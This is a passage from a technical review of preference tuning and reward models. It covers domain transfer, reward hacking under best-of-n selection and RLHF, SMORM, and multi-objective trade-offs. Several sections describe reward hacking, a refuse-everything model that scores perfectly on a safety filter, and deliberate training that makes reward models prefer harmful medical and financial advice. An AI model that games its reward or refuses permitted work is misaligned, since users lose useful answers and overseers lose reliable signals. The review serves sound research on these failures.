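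### Cooking advice from an engineer

Nearly all the gaps between engineering and cooking are small. Karouzos and colleagues infer that general signs of helpfulness carry over more easily than the style of a news summary. However, training on engineering questions barely changed the results. The untuned Llama model won 61.4 per cent of comparisons on cooking, and the five preference-tuned versions won between 58.1 and 62.0 per cent. On engineering itself, DPO after SFT left the result unchanged. These results are as consistent with the models having learned little as with helpfulness carrying over.

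The judge may also have missed a real difference. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour. The DPO model trained on engineering answers said that they stop the meat from sticking and soak up fat that would otherwise smoke or catch fire. A version also trained on cooking answers discussed stock and gravy. The judge can rate both answers as helpful, although a cook may expect the second kind.

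To test whether the judge was insensitive, Karouzos and colleagues told it to act as a culinary critic and penalise engineering jargon. The win rate of the engineering-trained DPO model fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent. They conclude that an insensitive judge partly explains the small gaps.

The new judge also has problems. A Llama model with SFT on the cooking forum's own answers lost 3.5 points under it, slightly more than the 3.0 lost by the model with SFT on engineering answers. The penalty therefore can't be due only to engineering style. The judge's instructions call for a "professional culinary persona", which ordinary forum users may not have. The human validation covered the original question of which answer was more helpful, and its annotators needed no cooking expertise.

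### Safety training that did carry over

The safety score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated content filter, did not flag. SFT on cybercrime prompts left the score on violence prompts at about 39 to 42 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues take this to confirm that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not carry over to violence. But the scores on cybercrime prompts were also below 47 per cent, so the models had not reliably learned to refuse cybercrime requests.

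Several other runs on OLMo improved more. They all used only preferences about cybercrime, and any SFT stage also used cybercrime data.

| Training of OLMo | Cybercrime | Violence | Change on cybercrime | Change on violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 48.2 | – | – |
| SFT, then ORPO | 47.7 | 41.9 | +12 | −6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.3 | 46.6 | +10 | −2 |
| DPO without SFT | 55.2 | 58.1 | +19 | +10 |
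| SFT, then KTO | 65.7 | 61.6 | +30 | +13 |
| KTO without SFT | 74.5 | 76.5 | +39 | +28 |

The three largest gains on cybercrime carried over to violence, at least in part, but the two smallest did not. KTO without SFT was the clearest success. It also worked on Llama, raising the violence score from 32.9 to 70.5 per cent, whereas KTO after SFT raised it only to 35.5 per cent. Safety training can therefore carry over to another kind of harm, but whether it does can depend on whether SFT comes first.

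It is unclear why KTO did so well. Its loss compares each answer's change in probability with the model's average drift $z_0$ from the reference model:

$$s(x,y) = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right)$$

KTO training pushes $s$ up for answers labelled desirable and down for those labelled undesirable. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these separate labels may explain any advantage KTO has. They derived the labels from the same pairwise safety rankings that DPO uses, so KTO had no extra information about which answers were unsafe, and any advantage must come from how it uses the rankings.

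The filter also can't measure whether a model remained useful. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect safety score, and Liang and colleagues' PPO variant showed that this can happen. For multi-objective alignment, the experiment therefore provides some evidence about harmlessness in a new domain but none about its balance with helpfulness.

### Offline and online training

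Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between offline and online methods to the answers each trains on. Offline methods train repeatedly on the same source answers, and each step reinforces whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including incidental features of Reddit style. Online methods train on fresh answers from the current model, so they don't keep reinforcing one fixed set of patterns. The KL penalty also keeps the model near its starting point.

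This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The reward model in the online runs learned from the same Reddit rankings, so it could pass on the same incidental features of style. DPO, like GRPO, has a reference model, and the team set $\beta$ to 0.1 for both. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times higher for DPO than for GRPO, so DPO may have moved further from its starting point. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because KTO's was slightly lower than GRPO's and KTO still showed a gap of 30 points on Llama's summaries.

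A theoretical argument for part of the account comes from Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. They calculate how strongly DPO's loss responds to small changes in the probabilities of the winning and losing answers:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}$$

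If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.001, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability as to the preferred answer's. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely, without making the preferred answer much more likely. Ma and colleagues argue that this can leave too much probability on answers outside the training data.

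They illustrate the effect with a simulation of one prompt and 100 possible answers. When the training pairs came evenly from all 100, DPO's strongest updates could fall on answers far from both the model's most likely answers and the best ones. PPO-like updates were smaller for answers the model was unlikely to give. When the pairs came from the model's own distribution, as is common in online training, the two methods behaved similarly. On this account, the source of the answers matters more than the choice between DPO and PPO. That would favour methods such as Gupta and colleagues' online DPO over training on a fixed dataset.

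However, the theory holds the prompt fixed and assumes that changing the score of one answer barely affects the others, so it applies to unfamiliar answers to a familiar prompt. With an online method, a model trained on Reddit posts writes new summaries during training, but the posts still come from Reddit. Training on these summaries may make the model more robust to its own mistakes without preparing it to summarise news articles.

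Earlier work compared RLHF with SFT but not with offline preference methods. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to out-of-distribution data but produced less varied output. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also described RLHF models' generalisation to new prompts as impressive. The newer Llama results partly agree, since DPO, PPO and GRPO each improved on SFT's news score by 22 to 24 points, but on OLMo only ORPO improved on it by more than four.

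Other recent studies don't settle which type of training carries over best. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found that the best method depended on which quality they measured. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models trained on a weaker model's labels could do well on data like their training data and still fail on other preference datasets.

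Theory offers only limited reassurance about new prompts. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the training data cover those features well. Bounds of this type normally compare training data with fresh data from the same source. Training on more Reddit posts would tighten such a bound for unseen Reddit posts, but would not extend it to news.

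Karouzos and colleagues tested each pair of domains in only one direction and only in English, and they warn that larger models may behave differently. Their results are good evidence that transfer depends on the model, the task and the SFT stage, but much weaker evidence for a general rule that online training carries over and offline training does not.

### Preferences written by a larger model

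The largest improvements came from pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger teacher model makes training data for the target domain. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to every target prompt. Karouzos and colleagues marked all three as winners over the dataset's original answer, without comparing each pair. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's answer 96.5 per cent of the time on news and 97.5 per cent on cooking.

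Both training stages then used this data, and even SFT alone raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4 per cent. On cooking questions the same approach reached 76.0 per cent. Part of the gain was to be expected from the design, because GPT-5-nano judges each model's answer against a human reference, and the model is trained to imitate a teacher whose answers GPT-5-nano almost always chooses over that reference.

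To separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of the domain, the team also trained Llama on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts.

| Training data for Llama | SFT, Reddit / news | SFT and DPO, Reddit / news |
|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.6 / 36.1 | 89.9 / 58.1 |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.4 / 44.2 | 90.5 / 62.9 |
| Teacher's summaries of news articles | 95.7 / 83.4 | 95.8 / 78.5 |

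With DPO, replacing the original Reddit data with the teacher's Reddit summaries added 4.8 points on news, and switching to the teacher's news summaries added another 15.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on data from the target domain.

The Reddit scores complicate this conclusion. After SFT on the teacher's news summaries, Llama won 95.7 per cent of comparisons on Reddit, 23 points more than after SFT on the teacher's Reddit summaries. Relevance to news can't explain an improvement on Reddit. The news data may have taught the model a format that this judge prefers in any domain, in which case format also explains part of the gains on news.

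The amount of pseudo-labelled data doesn't seem to explain the result. The news collection has about 287,000 articles. When the team repeated the training with a tenth of the pseudo-labelled data, the win rate on news rose from 83.4 to 83.7 per cent for SFT, from 83.0 to 84.4 for KTO and from 82.4 to 82.6 for ORPO, but fell by 1.4 points for DPO.

Pseudo-labelling also produced the highest safety scores. The teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests firmly and offer safe alternatives. On Llama, every method except PPO then scored above 95 per cent on violence prompts and above 99 per cent on cybercrime prompts, although the teacher had only answered prompts about violence. Safety behaviour thus carried over again to a different kind of harm, but it was easy to undo. On OLMo, SFT on the teacher's answers gave 99.8 per cent on cybercrime and 95.6 per cent on violence, and further training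 with DPO on the same synthetic data cut these scores to 74.5 and 63.1 per cent.

However, tuning also reduced the variety of the summaries. To measure this, the team had Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same article. A value near zero means the 16 summaries have almost the same meaning.

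| Method | Diversity after source-only training | Diversity after pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Karouzos and colleagues say that online training preserves diversity, and after pseudo-labelling the online methods PPO and GRPO did keep about three times as much diversity as the other methods. But after source-only training, PPO had the lowest diversity of all methods, and KTO, an offline method, had the highest of the preference methods.

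Summaries of different articles also became more alike. The pseudo-labelled DPO model began its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology with "The article discusses". Stock phrases like this appeared in about 10 per cent of its summaries, 10.5 per cent of the teacher's and 0.2 per cent of those written by people. The judge is given one article at a time, so it can't detect the repetition.

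The 16 summaries of an article were less varied after pseudo-labelling, but they also contradicted each other less, which is useful in news. Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling for tightly constrained tasks and SFT on mixed data for creative ones. Low variety can weaken multi-objective control if the weights only select among several drafts. When the drafts are nearly identical, changing the weights can make little difference to the output.

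## Do reward models still score correctly on unfamiliar data?

Varied drafts are useful only if the reward models rank them correctly, and online training relies on the same rankings. A reward model may have to score unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar answers, which Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024; a different team from PARM's) call prompt shift and response shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Optimising the language model causes response shift by itself, because the model's answers change as it trains.

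The evidence on this question comes from tests of reward models, most of them small and open. None comes from complete systems with adjustable weights.

### How selection magnifies an error

The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the user receives the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts:

$$y_{\text{BoN}}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x,y)$$

Suppose that one draft in a hundred is confident but false, and that the reward model scores these drafts above all others because of their tone but ranks every other pair correctly. It would rank about 98 per cent of random pairs correctly, because it fails only when exactly one of the two drafts is false. But when it is used to select the best of $n$ drafts, it selects a false one whenever they include at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

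| Drafts | Chance that the user receives a false answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 405 | 98% |

Scoring errors do damage here when they put a bad answer at the top, and a larger search finds more of these errors. Misranking two mediocre drafts is harmless, since neither would be chosen. Reinforcement learning has the same effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, overrating an answer by $\delta$ multiplies its odds relative to any correctly scored answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 148. Raising the score in this way without improving the quality it is meant to measure is called reward hacking.

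With several objectives, an error of $e_i$ in a reward model with weight $w_i$ changes the weighted total by $w_i e_i$. A user who raises the weight on harmlessness to 0.9 therefore relies almost entirely on the harmlessness model scoring the prompt correctly.

### What the benchmarks vary

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models change their standard when the user asks for something different. They took 1,097 tasks from chat, creative writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, designed to make that answer the only suitable one. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", the user asks for a precise legal definition in one prompt and an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop in another.

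The best of 24 reward models ranked 70 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the task was to pick the right answer out of four, the best score was only 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The domain mattered less than one might expect. The model with the best pairwise score reached 73 per cent on chat and safety, 68 on writing and 66 on reasoning.

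The benchmark's correct answers are only as reliable as the models that wrote the prompts, although other models reviewed the data and people checked a fifth of it. The safety part contains only harmless requests that sound alarming, so it doesn't test whether a reward model recognises harm.

An older benchmark, RM-Bench, varies style separately from correctness. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of nine open reward models on it. When the better answer was also the more detailed one, the models ranked 81 to 90 per cent of pairs correctly. When the better answer was concise and the worse one detailed, they ranked 44 to 56 per cent correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Yet all nine score above 86 per cent on RewardBench, a widely used general benchmark. When a language model is optimised against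 a reward model, a consistent bias towards detail is more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors, because the language model can easily learn to write longer answers.

Rewording the request can also change the scores. RMGAP includes two paraphrases of every prompt, and Zhou and Li found that reward models which output a single number tended to combine accuracy with stable rankings better than language models acting as judges. In robotics, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that many general-purpose vision-language models judged the same recorded behaviour differently when the instruction was paraphrased, while two dedicated reward models were much more stable. Accuracy and stability were separate properties in that study, since a model could be accurate on average and still give contradictory verdicts, or be consistently wrong.

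### Implicit and explicit rewards

In 2024 Lin and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with the scores of ordinary, explicit reward models, which have an output layer for the score. They trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference datasets, and tested each model on held-out data from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

The explicit model was ahead in 52 per cent of the comparisons on familiar data, roughly a tie, and in over 90 per cent on unfamiliar data. The implicit reward lost a further 3 per cent of accuracy on average and 7 per cent at most. It also did worse in separate tests where the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, and where Llama 3 wrote new answers to familiar prompts.

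The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on a small Gemma model, ranking its new answers with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1 per cent with the implicit one.

Later work narrowed this finding. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types of reward model on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were more robust on paraphrased or translated test answers, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to lie more in unfamiliar wording than in unfamiliar subjects.

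Some researchers had suggested another cause, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that requires finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model's 98.0 per cent, yet it never produced a correct route. They also proved that an implicit model can rank answers correctly while its probability of writing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor.

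Razin and colleagues explain the difference by how each type of reward model calculates its score. An explicit reward model applies its output layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. If two answers mean the same and have similar representations, training that raises one score tends to raise the other. An implicit reward model adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of "see a doctor today" may do nothing for the score of "get medical help before tonight", or even lower it. The researchers derive this from the training equations. They also show simplified cases in which an implicit model fails on unseen tokens, while an explicit one succeeds if its representations are well organised.

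This doesn't fully account for the earlier result on news articles, where only the prompts were supposed to change. News summaries probably also use different words from summaries of Reddit posts, so the test may have combined both kinds of shift. Either way, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is too sweeping in rating out-of-distribution generalisation as "strong" for RLHF and "weak" for DPO. Explicit reward models have still done better in tests where style and stated preferences vary. In Zhou and Li's test of two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the explicit reward model ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4 per cent.

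A model that ranks responses poorly can still write well. Karouzos and colleagues found that Llama models trained on Reddit with DPO and with GRPO wrote almost equally good news summaries. The weakness of the implicit reward matters most when a method uses it as a score. Multi-objective decoding does this, because multiplying the probabilities of several DPO-trained models amounts to adding their implicit rewards. It probably shares some of their sensitivity to wording, although neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tested this.

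### Can more objectives make a reward model more robust?

The main evidence that they can comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their method, SMORM (joint single and multi-objective reward model), trains one network with two output layers, or heads. One head learns an overall score from ranked pairs. The other learns separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, by imitating the scores of human annotators. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

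$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r_i(x,y) - a_i\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r_s$ is the overall score, $r_i$ is the predicted score for attribute $i$, $a_i$ is the annotators' score, and $K$ is the number of attributes. The heads share a network, so errors in the attribute scores also change the features used to calculate the overall score. A developer can use the overall score alone, the average of the attribute scores, or a combination of the two.

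To test on unfamiliar data, Zhang and colleagues used rankings from Skywork80K and attribute scores from HelpSteer2, which covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the first experiment, they kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in Skywork80K, so the attribute head received extra labels but no extra text. They took 20,000 prompts for PPO and 1,000 test prompts from a third dataset, Unified-Feedback. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model generated the answers.

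PPO and best-of-$n$ selection tried to maximise the score from the reward model under test, which served as the proxy. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, supplied the "gold" score, which stood in for true quality. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the language model is hacking the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the team raised $n$ from 1 to 405 and measured the distance from the original model as $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which goes from 0 to about 5.

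The table shows how the gold score changed as optimisation increased. The proxies also used the small Gemma model. ODIN is an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length, and GRM is another that keeps training the reward model to write text.

| Proxy | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Separate ranking and attribute models, combined | Rose steadily | Rose, but did worse than the ranking model alone |
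| SMORM | Rose more than all others | Rose more than all others |

ODIN's failure under PPO suggests that correcting for length alone is not enough. Adding attribute scores from a separate model helped under PPO but did harm under best-of-n, probably because the separate model was poor. A Gemma attribute model trained only on HelpSteer2 scored 55.8 per cent on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50. Combining it with a better ranking model mostly added noise. When the attribute and ranking heads shared a network and the rankings came from 40,000 Unified-Feedback examples, the average of the attribute scores reached 65.4 per cent.

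SMORM's overall score did about as well alone as when combined with the attribute scores. The benefit therefore came from learning the attributes during training, and the developer did not need to weigh the attribute scores against each other afterwards.

It is less clear that the experiment isolates the effect of unfamiliar data. In a parallel test, the team trained the reward models on Unified-Feedback, so the prompts were familiar. GRM's gold score under PPO rose and then fell in that test, but kept rising on unfamiliar prompts, which should have been harder. The training sets also differed in size and content, which may explain the reversal. When the reward models used the larger Mistral-7B, neither GRM nor the plain ranking model showed clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still did better. The listed PPO settings also put the KL penalty at zero, which removed the usual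 restraint on drifting from the starting model. These results are stronger evidence that SMORM withstands heavy optimisation than that it withstands a change of domain.

The gold score comes from another reward model and may share the proxy's biases, but two further tests don't depend on it. In the first, GPT-4o compared answers from models trained with PPO on familiar prompts, and preferred answers from models trained with SMORM to answers from those trained with the plain ranking model 71 to 76 per cent of the time. The second measured ranking accuracy after training on 400,000 pairs. On HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar benchmark, SMORM scored 83.2 per cent and the plain model 73.4. The gap was smaller on MT-Bench, also unfamiliar, where SMORM scored 73.4 per cent, the plain model 71.2, and a combination of three plain models 73.7.

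### What happens to the guarantee when objectives conflict

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the overall score works so well by itself. It states that, once both heads have finished training, the average attribute score cannot fall below a line that rises with the overall score:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The slope $c$ depends on how strongly the attribute scores rise with the overall score, and $\varepsilon$ allows for the part of the attribute scores that the overall score doesn't explain. If $c$ is positive, an answer can't get both a very high overall score and a very low average attribute score.

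The theorem assumes that the sum of the attributes does not correlate negatively with overall preference. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because better answers tend to be better in several respects. The assumption is plausible for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which make up most of the attributes in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues did not test conflicting objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

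The assumption can still hold despite such a conflict, but the guarantee is then weaker than it seems. The proof splits each attribute score into a multiple of the overall score, $b_i r_s$, and a remainder, and $c$ is the average of the $b_i$. Suppose that raters ranked answers by helpfulness alone, and that harmlessness falls by half a point for every point of helpfulness. This is roughly what Fu and colleagues' correlation of −0.51 on HH-RLHF would imply if both scores varied equally. Then $b$ is 1 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, so $c$ is 0.25. The theorem holds, and the lower bound on the average attribute score rises with the overall score, but harmlessness falls by half a point for each additional point of overall score.

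The average also gives every attribute the same weight, which a user of a multi-objective system may not want. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the slope in this example becomes $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.2$, so a higher overall score tends to go with a worse result by the user's standard. The slope turns negative once the weight on harmlessness passes two thirds. In the theorem, a negative sum sets $c$ to zero, and the floor no longer depends on the overall score.

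Even when the attributes agree, the floor applies to the predicted attribute scores, not the real qualities. Both heads use the same features, so both can be wrong at once on an unfamiliar prompt. Zhang and colleagues do not report measured values for $c$ or $\varepsilon$, and a large $\varepsilon$ would make the floor too low to matter.

Their measurements during PPO are more informative about conflict but have a similar limitation. When the plain ranking model was the proxy, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When SMORM was the proxy, all five rose. SMORM's attribute head produced the scores in both cases, and it shares a network with the score that PPO was maximising in the second, so the scores are not an independent check. SMORM is therefore good evidence that attribute labels can make one overall score harder to hack when the attributes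 mostly agree, but not that they make a weighted compromise between conflicting objectives more robust.

### How a thousand examples can reverse a reward model

A developer who finds that a reward model does badly in a new domain may train it further on examples from that domain. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show how far the effects of such training can spread when the examples are harmful. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one area produces harmful behaviour in others. Earlier work had found this effect in language models.

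The researchers trained two strong open reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, each on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. In every pair, they labelled the harmful answer as the better one. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer tells the parent to have the child examined that day, and the harmful one calls an emergency visit unnecessary. The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice, including law, careers, sport and home repairs. A different language model wrote these pairs, so the reward models could not succeed by recognising the style of the training answers.

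For comparison, Puri and Prakash trained the underlying language models on the same data, using either DPO or SFT on the harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful answer.

| Model | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Qwen reward model | 0 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| Llama language model, DPO | 24.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
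| Qwen language model, DPO | 22.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama language model, SFT | 24.8 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen language model, SFT | 22.5 | 46.3 | 47.4 |

The paper elsewhere gives 95.5 per cent instead of 97.6 for the Llama reward model after financial training, but the conclusion is the same with either figure. The reversal occurred in every area, though to different degrees. After medical training, the Llama reward model scored the harmful advice higher in all pairs about home repairs but in only 55 per cent of those about relationships.

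Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The gap is large, but the two were measured differently. Reward models were judged by which answer they scored higher, and language models by which answer had the higher average log-probability per token. Unlike the implicit reward, this average does not subtract the log-probability under the reference model. DPO may have made a harmful answer much more likely than before and still left it less likely than the sound one. The starting points also differ, at 0 per cent for the reward models and 22 to 25 per cent for the language models. When the DPO-trained models wrote their own answers to open-ended questions, none of the 800 answers met the paper's criteria for misalignment.

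A control experiment is more relevant to ordinary retraining. The team trained the Llama reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better. In the test pairs, the average lead of sound advice over harmful advice fell from 37.1 points to 3.0, and the model now scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5 per cent of pairs. The polite answers were also longer, more hedged and less specific, so politeness may not be the only cause. Even so, harmless training on one subject removed most of the safety margin on others. A smaller margin also has less effect on the combined score when a developer adds the scores of several reward models using fixed weights.

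The representations of sound answers and harmful answers moved closer together in both kinds of training. At the final token, where the model computes its score, the angle between them fell from 28 degrees to about 4. Only training on the harmful data then moved the harmful answers to the higher-scoring side. After 10 of 63 training steps, the angle had narrowed most of the way, but the ranking had not yet reversed.

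A standard benchmark would barely have revealed the damage. On RewardBench 2, the two reversed Llama models lost about 5 points overall and still scored higher than the untouched Qwen reward model. Their safety scores fell from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3 per cent, small drops for models that favour harmful advice nearly every time. The benchmark's safety questions are of a different kind, and Puri and Prakash accept that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. Given pairs of answers to broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama models favoured the harmful answer in only 17 and 37 per cent of cases.

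Both reward models come from the same developer, and nearly every result is based on a single training run. The team also did not train a language model against a reversed reward model to see whether it would become harmful. The more immediate lesson for a developer who retrains the harmlessness model for a new domain is to retest it on the old domains, using pairs that resemble the advice users will receive.

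## Does the balance between objectives hold when the data change?

A multi-objective system can miss the balance its user asked for even when its reward models are sound. If this already happens on familiar data, a change of domain can't be the cause, so any test in a new domain needs the result on familiar data as a baseline.

### Failures without a change of domain

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines control over helpfulness and harmlessness. It identifies two recurring failures. Conflicting gradients fragment behaviour across weight settings, and no weighted sum can reach certain compromises. In the paper's experiments, fixing only one of these failures was not enough.

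A gradient lists how much an objective would improve if each parameter rose slightly. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the gradient is (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. With equal weights of 0.5, training moves the parameters in the direction (1.5, 0.5). To a first approximation, helpfulness then rises by 6 units and harmlessness falls by 1, despite the equal weights. Both improve only if the weight on harmlessness is between 0.67 and 0.8. A preference-conditioned model uses the same parameters for every preference setting, so a training step for one setting can also undo progress on another. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) cites earlier work in which summing the objectives made standard optimisers stall far from the Pareto front, even when a single solution was best for every objective.

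A model, like the third answer in the cleaning-products example, can be a compromise that no weights select. Suppose model P averages 90 points for helpfulness and 20 for harmlessness, Q averages 50 for both, and R averages 20 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness. No weights select Q, because its weighted average is always 50 and the better of P and R always scores at least 55.

A model that behaved like P half the time and like R the other half would average 55 on both qualities and so beat Q. But each user would still get a lopsided answer, and a model that scored 55 on both qualities in every answer would have the same averages.

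It is less clear how often real data have such gaps. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found no gaps in the front formed by the answers in HH-RLHF, and built a subset of the data to create one. When they chose training answers from that subset by weighted sum, none came from the gap. Parameter averaging has a separate limit. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) states a theorem that, for almost all penalties in the same family as the KL divergence, averaging can miss the front for some objectives and weights. Like Shi and colleagues' result, the theorem proves that failures exist but does not show how common they are.

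A model can also have good average scores and still produce broken text. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF with five existing methods and their own, ParetoHqD. ParetoHqD fine-tunes a separate model for each weight setting on about 100 high-scoring answers. They counted an answer as collapsed if it repeated a phrase of up to four words more than three times or had fewer than five words. One typical collapsed answer kept repeating "How are you?"

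| Model or method | Collapsed answers | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, untuned | 18.6% | – |
| SFT on the full dataset | 35.7% | – |
| MORLHF | 35.4% | 0.38 |
| Parameter averaging | 31.3% | 0.36 |
| MOD | 49.7% | 0.35 |
| MODPO | 14.0% | 0.51 |
| RiC | 41.9% | 0.63 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% | 0.75 |

RiC has the second-highest hypervolume even though two fifths of its answers collapsed. To avoid collapse, training on a small set of good answers seems to matter more than how the developer combines the scores. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, plain SFT on the full dataset, where the weights don't affect which answers the model sees, produced as much collapse as MORLHF. When they used a weighted sum to pick only 100 answers per setting, the collapse rate fell to 6.7 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for the first stage of their own method. Gu and colleagues instead blame weighted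 sums, which can give the same total to answers with very different trade-offs and so teach the model conflicting patterns.

### Side effects in rewritten text

Users also expect a model to preserve qualities they didn't ask it to change. This is easiest to test with qualities that can be measured without a reward model. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They used fixed formulas for all four, so a learned scorer's errors can't explain the failures. They put each quality on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes every text a point in a four-dimensional space.

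A request is a move from the original text $z_0$ to a target $z^*$, and the rewritten text lands at $\hat{z}$. The steering error is the distance between $z^*$ and $\hat{z}$. Let $d = z^* - z_0$ be the requested change and $m = \hat{z} - z_0$ the actual change. Chang and colleagues split $m$ into a part along the requested direction, $m_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $m_\perp$:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|d - m_\parallel\|}{\|d\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|m_\perp\|}{\|m\|}$$

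Suppose a user wants to raise reading difficulty by 0.4 and change nothing else, but the model raises it by 0.3 and also raises formality by 0.2. The steering error is 0.22 and the side-effect score is 0.55. Miscalibration is 0.25, because a quarter of the requested change is missing.

The main test used 64 texts from news, Reddit, novels and film synopses, with 32 requests for each. Every request asked for changes to three of the four qualities, using words such as "slightly" or "much" to indicate how large each change should be. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for outputs with random levels of each quality. Llama 3.1's median miscalibration fell from 0.67 with 8 billion parameters to 0.46 with 70 billion. Some of the remaining miscalibration is unavoidable because "slightly" has no exact meaning.

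Side effects improved much less. Among models that gave a single answer, Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.72, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual one. The other models included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, and none was newer than 2025.

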